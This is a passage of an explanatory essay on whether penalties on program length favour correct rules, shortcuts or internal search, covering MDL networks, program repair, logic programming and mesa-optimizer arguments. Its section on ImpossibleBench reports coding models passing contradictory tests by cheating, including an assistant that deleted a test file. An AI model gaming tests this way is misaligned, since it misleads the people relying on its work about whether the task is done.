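In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) searched directly for recurrent networks with a short total description. Recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The researchers scored each network by the length of a two-part code for the network and its training strings.

The network's code lists its units, connections and weights. It represents each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a shorter encoding than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is larger. A genetic algorithm evolved 125,000 networks at a time over 25,000 generations.

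In one task, the strings consisted of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the network had to predict each next symbol. Given 100 strings with at most 14 a's, the search found a network that was right at every predictable step in strings with 15 to 1,015 a's. The network found from 500 strings has a single hidden unit that adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. Because this network is small, Lan and colleagues could prove that it handles strings of every length. They also trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, and none was right at every predictable step.

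Another search learned binary addition from all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. It found a network that stores the carry from one digit to the next, and Lan and colleagues proved that this network adds any two numbers correctly. The best standard network scored 79.4% on new pairs.

These results go beyond the Occam bound, which gives no guarantee for strings longer than any in the source. The shortest network that fitted the short strings was a counter, and a counter also works on long ones. The choice of language helped, since a counter needs only one unit connected to itself.

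However, a preference for simple rules does not guarantee an exact counter. McCoy and Griffiths trained a network to imitate a Bayesian learner's prior preferences among languages. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) found that on the same kind of strings, this network predicted the end too early, by a margin that grew with string length.

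Lan and colleagues also tested each part of the score alone. Minimising only the network's length produced a network with no hidden units or connections. Minimising only the code length of the data produced a network with 126 units and 299 connections, which gave zero probability to some correct symbols in the test. With both parts, the search found a network with one hidden unit and seven connections that achieved the best possible test score.

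### Starting from a correct network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether a search's score favours keeping a correct network that is there from the start. For each of six artificial languages, they put a "golden" network, whose predictions matched the true probabilities, into a population of random networks. They then ran a genetic search on 500 training strings for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours.

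They compared four scores, all of which included the code length of the training data. One added the description length of the network, as MDL requires. L1 regularisation added the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 added the sum of their squares. The last score had no penalty, but the search capped networks at three times the length of the golden network. L1 and L2 are common in machine learning, but they measure the size of the weights, not the information in them. A small weight with many digits can store a lot of data while adding little to either penalty.

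The languages included the strings of a's and b's and a version with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Dyck-1 consists of balanced brackets of one kind, which a network can check with a counter. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket and requires a stack, a memory of the open brackets and their order. The other two were nested additions and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

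In the table below, the gap is the percentage by which the code length of the test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means the network gave zero probability to a symbol that came next. Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with a tiny probability to keep the score finite.

| Language | Golden network (bits) | Network chosen by MDL (bits) | Gap, MDL | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, no penalty |
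|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2%* | 11.4%* | 13.0%* |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%* | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5%* | 10.7%* | 15.1%* |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1%* | 21.3%* | 12.5%* |
| Nested addition | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0%* | 1.4%* | 7.0%* |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 | 2.0%* | 12.6%* | 21.0%* | 39.4%* |

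The Dyck-1 row shows how the other scores failed. The network chosen under L2 took 1,140 bits to describe, ten times as many as the golden network. It encoded the training strings in 65 fewer bits because it had learned chance patterns in the sample, and its test gap was 10.7%. MDL would score it worse than the golden network, because the 65 bits saved on the data are far fewer than the roughly 1,000 extra bits needed to describe the network.

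MDL did not change the length of the golden network in the first three languages, but those networks had themselves come from an MDL search. The three hand-designed golden networks were longer than necessary, and MDL shortened each by 44% to 55%. The experiment is therefore better evidence against L1 and L2 than for MDL's ability to preserve any correct network.

The test also provides little evidence about long strings. Abudy and colleagues weighted each test string by its true probability, so rare long strings barely affected the score. Their Dyck tests stopped at ten symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. Lan and colleagues' tests were more demanding in this respect because they used much longer strings.

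A second experiment fixed the structure of the golden network and let the search change only its weights and biases. The gaps under L1 and L2 shrank to 0.2% or less in the first two languages and to about 1% in Dyck-1. Much of the earlier gaps in these languages therefore came from extra units and connections, which L1 and L2 hardly penalise if the weights are small. In Toy-English the gaps remained large, at 12.7% under L1 and 39.3% under L2, against 0.8% under MDL. A third experiment used gradient training and left out MDL because its penalty is not differentiable. Training started from correct networks for three of the languages and moved away from them under L1, under L2 and with no penalty.

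### Two networks that were too short

In Dyck-2, MDL chose a network that was 252 bits shorter than the golden one but encoded the training strings in about 9 bits more. Its total was 2,457 bits against 2,701, so it was better by the MDL score, although it was 2% worse on the test. The golden network's excess length does not explain this choice, because in the fixed-structure experiment MDL found a 490-bit network that matched the golden one on both training and test strings, and its total of 2,612 bits was still higher than 2,457.

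More data would change the result. The 327-bit network is 163 bits shorter than the 490-bit one, but it needs about 0.0175 more bits to encode each training string, or about 0.05 more for each test string. At those rates, the more accurate 490-bit network would have the lower total once there were between 3,500 and 9,300 strings. With only 500, its accuracy saves too few bits to make up for its extra length, so MDL selects the shorter network.

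The Toy-English network had a different fault. At 414 bits, it was less than half as long as the golden network, and it fitted the training strings slightly better, so its score gave no reason to reject it. But in the test it assigned zero probability to a word that the grammar allows. Without the adjustment for zeros, one training sentence of that kind would have taken infinitely many bits to encode and ruled the network out, but evidently the 500 included none.

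The Occam bound does not rule out this sort of failure. If an error means giving zero probability to a word that comes next, the network made no errors on the 500 training strings. With δ = 0.01 and a network of 414 bits, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 58%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% would take about 5,800 strings. The true error rate may be far lower, but 500 strings are too few for the theory to show it.

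Lan and colleagues had used 20,000 strings for Dyck-2, enough to justify a longer network, but their search started from random networks and never found a working stack. The best network it found had an MDL score of 148,497 bits. A correct stack network that they had designed by hand scored 693 bits better, at 147,804. They suggest that a stack may be useful only when complete, in which case a genetic search could not reach one through a series of small improvements.

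## The case that short programs are shortcuts

A length penalty favors shorter programs wherever the data allow them, sometimes at the expense of correctness. When Abudy and colleagues used only 500 training strings, the penalty led their search to two networks that were too short to be correct. It can likewise select any rule that is shorter than the intended one and almost as accurate on the training data.

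### A proxy with a few exceptions

In the earlier example of 100 input-output pairs, a 60-bit rule calculates every output and a lookup table takes 800 bits. Suppose the language also contains a 20-bit proxy, a cruder rule that gives the right output in 98 cases and the wrong one in two. Listing each exception takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits to identify the case and 8 to correct the output. Every rule must also say how many exceptions it has, so that cost cancels out. The proxy's total is

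20 + 2 × (6.6 + 8) ≈ 49 bits,

which beats the true rule's 60.

With 1,000 pairs and the same error rate of 2%, the proxy has 20 exceptions of about 18 bits each. Its total rises to about 379 bits, while the true rule still takes 60. The proxy becomes longer than the true rule at the third exception, which should occur after about 150 pairs at this error rate.

A proxy that is g bits shorter than the true rule keeps its lead until the number of exceptions exceeds

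g / (log₂ n + b),

where n is the number of cases and b the number of bits needed to correct an output. In the example this is 40/14.6, or about 2.7. If each output were a single bit, identifying an exception would be enough to correct it, so b would be zero and the proxy would survive six exceptions among 100 cases.

The lookup table grows with every case, so the penalty soon rules it out, but a shortcut grows only when a case contradicts it. If none does, the proxy stays at 20 bits, and the length prior favours it over the true rule by about a trillion to 1 (2^40). A million more cases that agree with both rules would not change those odds.

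A search that accepts only programs that fit every example would reject the proxy at its first exception, but it would also reject the true rule if a single output were recorded wrongly.

### Shortcuts that fit every case

Yang and colleagues give an example with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In each positive case, the graph is a single ring with two marked points opposite each other. In each negative case, it is two separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule checks that the points lie on the same ring and are half its length apart. A simpler rule that checks only whether any path connects the points classifies every training case correctly. It fails on a ring where the marked points are neighbours, but the training source never produces such a ring.

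The remedy is to add cases on which the rules disagree. For the arithmetic expressions in their experiments, Yang and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to add every subproblem on its own to the training set. No rule that fits all the data can then be shorter than the shortest rule for isolated subproblems. This removes the shortcut's advantage in length, although the search could still select it if the lengths tie or the search is imperfect. Designing such cases requires some idea of what the shortcut might be. Systems that learn from many tasks face a similar problem when they memorise the training tasks.

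Programming by example, in which a system writes a program from a few inputs and outputs supplied by a user, constantly has this difficulty. Suppose a spreadsheet user wants the year from each label and types "2019" next to "Report 2019". The constant "2019" fits, and so do "the last four characters", "the text after the first space" and "the first number". A second row, with "2021" next to "Invoice 2021", rules out only the constant. The other three programs give different outputs for "Report 2019 final", and the two examples do not determine which one the user meant.

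Hocquette and Cropper (2026) write in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* that a common approach is to return the shortest program that fits. They also describe systems that rank programs by domain-specific rules, including one by Singh and Gulwani that uses machine learning to learn its ranking. Such a ranking uses knowledge of what users usually want, which a program's length may not reflect.

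### Repairs that delete the feature

Automated program repair provides evidence from real software. A repair system takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which it fails, and tries edits until the program passes them all. GenProg evolves its edits by genetic programming. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. Many had passed only because the tests were too weak. In the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked that the program exited without reporting an error but did not check the image it produced. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 gave the correct output on all the test inputs, and 104 of those 110 were equivalent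 to deleting part of the program or making it return early. GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

Often only one test used the defective feature, so deleting the feature made that test pass and broke no others. In libtiff, for instance, the patches removed a faulty check against oversized numbers. This reopened a security hole through which an attacker could run code on the user's machine.

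Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. For the defects it patched, Kali had between 737 and 1,699 candidate edits, so 11 bits are enough to specify any one of them. A patch that adds new logic must specify the new code as well as its location, which usually takes many more bits. None of these systems explicitly penalised length during the search, but a penalty on edit length would have favoured deletions even more.

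Stronger tests removed the bad patches. Qi and colleagues added a test to expose each incorrect GenProg patch and ran the system again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and after two more tests it produced none. Once the tests ruled out the shortcuts, GenProg had nothing left to select, partly because its search space contained few correct patches. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only three of those patches.

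Information from outside the tests was more useful. Prophet learned from successful human repairs which kinds of patch tend to be correct, and it repaired 14 of the defects correctly. In description-length terms, its learned ranking works like a code that gives plausible repairs shorter codewords than deletions.

### Trimming patches and adding tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how well patches generalise, using two independent sets of tests for each program. They used 998 faulty versions of six small programs students had submitted in an introductory programming course. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests. The second set, mostly generated by a tool from a model solution, then tested the patches on other inputs.

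The median patch from each system passed 75% of the second set of tests. Patches based on more of the instructor's tests did better. When a program already passed most of its tests, the systems were more likely to break something than to improve it. The students' own corrections also overfitted, and the difference between students and systems was not statistically significant.

Smith and colleagues also compared GenProg's patches before and after it trimmed them to remove unnecessary edits. Trimming made no significant difference to how many tests the patches passed. This is direct evidence that a shorter patch is not always better, but it does not cover every kind of length penalty. Trimming only removes edits that the training tests do not need, so it cannot replace a wrong repair with a correct one.

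One example is a function that should return the median of three numbers. A student's version failed on the input (2, 0, 1), whose median is 1. GenProg tried to repair it using six automatically generated tests, and one of its patches made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for (2, 0, 1), which was the only test with three different numbers in which the second was smaller than the first. For (6, 2, 8), however, the patched function returns 8 instead of 6. It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than before the repair.

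With another random seed, GenProg found a patch that gives the right median for any three numbers. Both patched functions pass all six training tests. The wrong one contains 12 comparisons and the right one 13, so a penalty on the number of comparisons would select the wrong one. Adding (6, 2, 8) to the tests would expose the error.

### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

Language models that write code can also pass tests without solving the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often they do so by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test for a function that recognises prime numbers might require it to reject 7. A solution that follows the instructions fails such a test, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.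 The wording of the prompt, the model's access to the tests and the feedback it received all significantly affected how often models cheated.

These shortcuts need not be short. A function that recognises primes correctly but makes an exception for 7 is longer than one without the exception. A length penalty would count against the exception, and a two-part code would include it only if it took fewer bits than recording the altered test as an error. The benchmark therefore shows that models exploit tests, but not that a preference for short code is the reason. Other shortcuts are very short. *ImpossibleBench* quotes a developer whose coding assistant deleted the test file when tests failed.

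### Length penalties on logic programs

Inductive logic programming allows a more direct comparison of length penalties. Its programs are sets of logical rules that should cover the positive examples of a relation and exclude the negative ones. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes the field's version of a lookup table, a program with a separate rule for each positive example. Such a program rejects every new input.

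Hocquette and Cropper compared seven ways of scoring these programs on more than 1,000 tasks in 25 domains, including games, chemistry and puzzles with coloured grids. Earlier comparisons had used searches that might miss the best-scoring program. Hocquette and Cropper extended a system called Popper, which is guaranteed to find that program, so differences in the results came from the scores rather than search failures.

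Three of the scores did best overall. One counted only errors on the training examples, and another also counted errors but used program size to break ties. The third was a simple form of MDL,

false positives + false negatives + size,

where size is the number of literals, the basic statements that make up the rules. The score with the tie-break ranked first in 15 domains, MDL in 10 and errors alone in 7, including ties. In average accuracy on new examples, errors alone scored 88%, errors with the tie-break 87% and MDL 83%.

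MDL did best with more than 100 positive examples and poorly with fewer than ten. In a university database, one candidate program had five literals and covered five positive examples, but it also covered two negative ones. Compared with an empty program, it adds 7 to the score for its literals and the negative examples it covers, and removes only 5 for the positive ones. MDL therefore selects the empty program, which covers nothing and is an extreme case of a program that is too short.

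The calculation also depends on how the score converts errors and literals into bits. Hocquette and Cropper's version weights errors and literals equally, though, as they note, other encodings are possible. The university database has about 24,600 training examples, so identifying one exception among them takes about 14.6 bits. The candidate program makes three fewer errors than the empty one, which saves about 44 bits. It therefore lowers the total if its five literals take less than 8.8 bits each. There are 12 relations, so naming one takes about 3.6 bits and leaves about 5 for its variables. This encoding might therefore accept the program that the simpler score rejects.

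*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) measures length with a code based on probabilities instead of a simple count. Its system learned better than an earlier MDL system from small samples and from samples with unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some of MDL's weakness with little data therefore comes from how these systems measure length.

Hocquette and Cropper also isolated the effect of size by comparing scores with and without the tie-break, and found that it was usually small. When the main criterion was the total number of errors, preferring the smaller program lowered accuracy by 4% on a set of drug-design tasks and raised it by 1% on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule. Across domains, the difference was statistically significant for synthetic data but not for real-world data.

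They suggest this is because people who construct artificial datasets often give them simple underlying rules. Preferring small programs also helped with tasks that need recursion, where a compact program that calls itself can handle inputs of any size. The counting networks that Lan and colleagues found fit this pattern, since their languages had exact rules with short descriptions. Data from chemistry or web pages may have no such rule.

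### The older dispute over Occam's razor

Pedro Domingos had made a more general objection in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999). He accepted one of two versions of the razor, that if two models are equally accurate on new cases, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is useful in itself. He rejected the other, that if two models are equally accurate on the training cases, the simpler is likely to be more accurate on new ones.

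Part of the argument is that the Occam bound relies on there being few candidates, not on their being simple. According to Hocquette and Cropper, Zahálka and Železný later found that overfitting was related to the number of hypotheses tested, not to their complexity.

In *Further Experimental Evidence Against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), Geoffrey Webb added branches to decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it, without changing how the trees classified any training case. The new branches affected only regions without training cases, where they assigned classes on the assumption that similar objects usually belong to the same class. On average over a range of common tasks, the larger trees classified new cases more accurately than the originals. Murphy and Pazzani had also found that, among trees that fit the training data perfectly, slightly larger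 ones were often more accurate than the smallest.

Defenders of the razor reply that the number of branches is a poor measure of description length. Scott Needham and David Dowe (2001) repeated the test with message length, the two-part measure that Wallace and Boulton had introduced, and found support for the razor in that form. Esmeir and Markovitch also found that smaller trees tended to generalise better. Webb's result is still a problem for anyone who expects penalising a program's visible size to improve accuracy, because in that experiment the assumption about similar objects was a better guide than size.

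The Occam bound still holds despite these objections because it limits each program's error rate separately, without implying that the shorter of two programs is more accurate. If a 20-bit program and a 60-bit program both fit 1,000 cases, then with δ = 0.01 the bounds are about 1.8% and 4.6%. Both programs can satisfy their bounds even if the longer one is perfect and the shorter one errs 1% of the time.

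### When every model is wrong

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification Under Misspecification* (2007), Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that MDL can keep selecting an inferior rule however large the sample becomes, even when a better rule has a short description. The proof applies to rules that output one of two classes and to a code that treats each rule's errors as random and equally likely in every case.

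A simplified version of their argument starts with a task in which 40% of the cases are hard. One good rule gets a quarter of the hard cases wrong and all the easy ones right, so its error rate is 10%. The language also contains infinitely many bad rules, which get the easy cases right but do no better than chance on the hard ones, so each has an error rate of 20% on new cases.

A sample of 1,000 cases contains about 400 hard ones. A bad rule matches all 400 with probability 2^(−400), so a search through about 2^400 bad rules should find one that fits the whole sample by luck. An efficient code names that rule in about 420 bits. The good rule has a short name but makes about 100 errors. Even a code that ignores the order of the errors needs log₂ C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits, to specify which cases the rule gets wrong. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, although that rule will make twice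 as many errors as the good one on new cases.

More data does not help, because the total number of bits for each rule grows in proportion to the sample, at about 0.4 bits per case for the lucky rule and about 0.47 for the good rule. A larger sample eliminates the previous lucky rule, but another one further down the list takes its place.

The selected program in this example is much longer than the good one, so the length penalty is too weak. The proxy with two exceptions and the empty logic program are examples of a penalty that is too strong. According to Hocquette and Cropper, Kearns and colleagues (1995) gave theoretical and experimental evidence that no penalty based only on training error and the structure of the model can work well at every sample size.

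Grünwald and Langford's result requires that every candidate misdescribe the source. Here, the code is designed for evenly spread errors, but all the errors fall in the hard cases. A theorem by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover (1991) shows that a two-part code eventually selects the true source if that source is among the candidates and the cases are independent. A designer rarely knows whether the candidates include the true source.

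Changing the balance between length and fit also solves the problem. For large samples, the Occam bound for imperfect rules limits the error rate to about 10% for the good rule and 37% for the lucky one, so it favours the good rule. Grünwald later proposed counting each bit of unexplained data as less than one bit of program, with a weight learned from the data. In this example, any weight below about 0.85 selects the good rule.

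That correction makes short proxies harder to remove. In the example of 100 pairs, with a weight of 0.85, each exception adds about 12.4 bits to the 20-bit proxy's total instead of 14.6. The proxy then still beats the true rule with three exceptions, and it takes a fourth to remove it.

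## The case that the shortest solver searches internally

Most of the short programs compared so far calculate the answer with a rule. A program can instead search for answers and test whether each one is good. Such a program may take very few bits even when the answers it finds are long and have no obvious pattern. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a length penalty favours mesa-optimizers, programs that search internally for outputs that score well on an objective.

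### The compression argument

The argument's premises are that some tasks require complex behaviour, that training generally favours simpler programs, and that a search procedure with a criterion is a compact way to produce such behaviour. A program that searches needs to contain only the method for finding good actions, which can be much shorter than a list of the actions. If it can also work out the important features of its surroundings while it runs, it needs to store less knowledge about them.

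In this argument, "complex" behaviour is behaviour that is long when written out case by case but has a short generator. Its Kolmogorov complexity is not high. If a 300-bit search program produces the behaviour, then the behaviour has a description of about 300 bits. Random labels have no such generator, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from compression.

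The main examples are Go, chess and shogi. Each has a vast number of positions, but searching through possible moves, guided by rules of thumb, works well in all of them. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a book of optimal chess openings with a program that searches through the consequences of moves. If the book covers 10,000 positions with about 30 legal moves each, storing the chosen moves alone takes 10,000 × log₂ 30, or about 49,000 bits. A much shorter search program could in principle find the same moves, but it would take far longer to run.

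A length penalty in a program search favors simple programs by construction. Whether gradient training has a similar preference is disputed. How short a searching program can be also depends on the task, because the program needs a way to predict what each option would lead to. In chess, the rules of the game provide this, and they are short. A program that controls a robot by searching might need a 10,000-bit model of the robot's surroundings, while a set of reflexes that does the same job might take 2,000 bits. Abram Demski notes in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model allows.

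*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) supports part of the argument with algorithmic information theory, concluding that policies which nearly maximise reward have a short description length. The instruction "choose the actions with the highest expected reward" is brief once the designer has specified the reward and the environment. But this is only one description of the policy, and another program with the same behaviour could be shorter still and involve no search.

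Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time, unlike a penalty on length, to disfavour mesa-optimizers. A search does work at run time that the training process could have done in advance, so a time penalty favours solvers that store the results instead.

### A maze in bits

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a program that must find a path through one long and complicated maze. Storing every turn takes many bits, while a general method for finding paths has a fairly short description. A search for short programs might therefore select a program that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one.

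Whether a path-finding program is shorter than a stored route depends on the length of the route. Suppose the path-finder takes 300 bits and each turn, left or right, takes one bit to store. The path-finder is then 700 bits shorter than a stored route of 1,000 turns, but 100 bits longer than a stored route of 200 turns.

Several short mazes can have the same effect as one long one. If each route has 50 turns, a lookup table for six mazes takes 300 bits, the same as the path-finder. From the seventh maze on, the path-finder is shorter. At 100 mazes the table takes 5,000 bits, and the length prior favours the path-finder by 2^4,700 to 1. Even the most efficient encoding of the table only delays this result, because the table still grows with its number of entries, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out.

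The path-finder is short because it receives the plan of the maze as input, and the length penalty does not include inputs. If the 1,000-turn route has no description shorter than 1,000 bits, the plan must contain at least about 700 bits of information, since the plan and the 300-bit program together determine the route. A program that also had to store the plan would therefore be no shorter than one that stored the route. The compression argument applies best to tasks in which the program receives most of the information it needs as input at run time.

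These calculations compare the path-finder only with stored routes. A 250-bit rule that solved the same mazes without comparing anything would be 50 bits shorter than the path-finder, no matter how many mazes there were.

### Task diversity without a length penalty

Hubinger and colleagues give a separate argument that varied tasks favour internal search. They measure optimisation in bits, the number of times a process halves the set of options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The training process can apply P bits of optimisation, and the environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy.

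Training can spend f(x) of its bits on producing a program that performs x bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs. It divides the remaining P − f(x) bits among the N situations, while the program can apply all x bits to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training chooses the x that maximises this sum.

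Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², so each additional bit of internal search uses more of the P bits than the last. Setting the derivative 1 − 2x/N to zero gives x = N/2. However, x cannot exceed 100, because a search of that power already uses all 10,000 bits.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
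| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With two kinds of situation, almost all the optimisation happens during training. With 100 kinds, the program itself does 40% of the optimisation, and with 200 or more it does all of it.

This model concerns diversity and does not include program length, and its predictions can differ from those of the compression argument. For a single maze, the diversity model predicts almost no internal search, while the compression argument predicts search whenever the route takes more than 300 bits to store.

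The gradual transition also depends on the choice of f. If f(x) were 100x, the best x would be zero for any N below 100 and would jump to 100 for any N above it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the effort needed to build a search procedure hardly depends on the environment. Another is that every situation needs its own policy, which is false for mazes that a single wall-following rule can solve. In that case, all the training effort could go into the one rule instead of being divided by N.

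### General-purpose search

A path-finder solves only one type of problem. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that selection for compactness on varied problems favours general-purpose search. Wentworth defines this as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

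Part of the argument is that large problems contain smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is another route-finding problem. A program that accepts its destination as an input can call itself with Sacramento in place of Seattle, a property Wentworth calls retargetability. A program with Seattle built in would need separate code for each leg.

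Suppose a task involves ten kinds of subproblem. Ten specialised planners of 300 bits each take 3,000 bits. A general planner of 500 bits, plus 20 bits to specify each goal, takes 700. Even with only two kinds of subproblem, the general planner is shorter, at 540 bits compared with 600. This saving depends on the general planner not growing much to handle the variety.

The search code might have to grow, because efficient search relies on heuristics (rules of thumb about where to look first). If every goal needed its own heuristics, they could cancel the saving in length. Wentworth answers that general methods exist for producing heuristics. One is problem relaxation, in which the program ignores some constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the original. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line. A program can therefore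 start with the squares closest to the exit in a straight line, and take the walls into account as it explores.

Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For someone with a crowded calendar, choosing a time slot first is a good way to plan a grocery trip, a workout or a holiday. The planner can store that heuristic once and use it for many goals.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) had criticised the compression argument two days before Wentworth's essay appeared. In a comment on the essay, Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses heuristics. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument for current machine learning, where networks run on a fixed amount of computation.

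Heuristics make a search faster but usually make the program longer, so a penalty on length alone favors leaving them out. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order and is probably the sorting method with the shortest description. For a list of 20 different items, it needs about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average. If a pure length penalty selects search at all, it will tend to select crude search of this kind. The efficient planner that Wentworth describes is more likely when selection also limits running time.

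### Direct rules that beat search

For many tasks, a formula or a fixed procedure is shorter than any search. The lowest point of the curve ax² + bx + c, with a positive, is at x = −b/(2a). A program that searched for it would need code to generate values of x, calculate the height of the curve at each and remember the best. But to find a whole number's smallest factor greater than 1, a program can try 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides the number. This search takes a few lines of code, and no comparably simple formula is known.

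Even in mazes, a direct rule can be enough. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks off every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the exit, until no such square remains. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route open. The program never proposes or compares routes, and it does not need to record distances.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a trained network uses a similar method. The network, from earlier work by Bansal and others, applies the same block of computation repeatedly. It was trained only on 9-by-9 mazes without loops. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every test maze of the same type, including 100 mazes of 99 by 99 squares.

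Knutson and colleagues then compared the network's outputs with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops. The two agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes that both failed to solve. Dead-end filling cannot remove loops, and the network also left loops in its answers.

The network's behaviour did not exactly match dead-end filling. In all the training mazes, the starting square had only one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed it to have more, the network's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. New networks trained on a set that included mazes with loops were more accurate overall but extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify these networks' algorithm.

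Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks might learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. The training had no explicit length penalty, so the experiment does not show which program is shortest, but it does show that a solver can generalise from small mazes to much larger ones without comparing routes. Vendrov had named randomised mazes as a domain where training might well select search, because they have few regularities to exploit. The mazes in this experiment were random but had no loops, a regularity that dead-end filling exploits. When loops allow several routes and the task is to find the shortest, a program must take their lengths into account in some way, so the case for search is stronger.

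### Two meanings of "search"

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process generates options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them. A control process gets only one attempt and must steer it towards a good result, as a thermostat or heat-seeking missile does.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection but not control. Demski points out that a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from formulas. Such a missile would reach its target reliably but would not count as an optimizer, because it never compares alternatives. A chess program combines selection and control, since it considers many moves before making one that it can't take back.

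Vendrov uses "search" for what Demski calls selection, and considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. A* is a central example. Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by a fixed series of steps, is not search at all, because it evaluates no candidates. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use a similarly narrow definition, in which an algorithm considers many plans and picks the best.

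Wentworth's definition is broader because it depends on inputs and outputs. In Wentworth's example, someone planning a grocery trip first looks for a gap in the calendar, then picks a shop near where they will be, and then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home. The person works through constraints and subproblems and rarely compares complete plans. Wentworth considers this a typical case of search, while Vendrov calls such reasoning "not very search-like".

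Critics replied that the broad definition covers too much. Oliver Sourbut noted that it seems to include matrix inversion, a direct way to fit a line to data. Another commenter thought it would include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems, but this leaves open how many problems are enough. Dead-end filling finds the route from any starting square to any exit in any maze without loops, so it arguably counts as search under the broad definition, though it does not under the narrow one.

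The compression argument is more convincing with the broad meaning. If a task includes a wide range of problems and a lookup table would be too long, the shortest program that solves them all must be some kind of general problem-solver. But this is close to the classical view that short programs generalise. With the narrow meaning, the claim is more specific: the program contains candidates and compares them against a criterion. This is less certain, because a direct rule can be shorter.

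*Searching for Search* adds that the candidates may be hard to recognise even if they exist. A chess player can look for threats before considering any move, and a program might likewise compare constraints or subproblems. Someone looking for complete plans in such a program would miss the search.

### How many short programs are optimizers

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) asks whether a policy that performs well across many environments must have the internal structure of an agent, and leaves the question open. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* notes that in any finite environment, some finite lookup table comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. A limit on program length can exclude such tables when they have to cover enough cases, but it does not exclude any other kind of short program.

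One commenter on Vendrov's essay argued that most short programs with roughly a given behaviour are not coherent optimizers. The shortest one could still be an optimizer, so the objection is weak against a search that returns only the shortest program. It matters more for a search that samples programs with probability proportional to 2^(−L).

Suppose the shortest solver is a 300-bit optimizer, and some 310-bit solvers do not search. Each of these has 1/1,024 of the optimizer's probability. If there are 1,024 of them, the random choice is as likely to produce one of them as the optimizer, and if there are a million, it is nearly 1,000 times as likely to. The commenter did not estimate how many such programs there are. Even if the compression argument is right about the shortest program, it does not establish what a typical short program is like.

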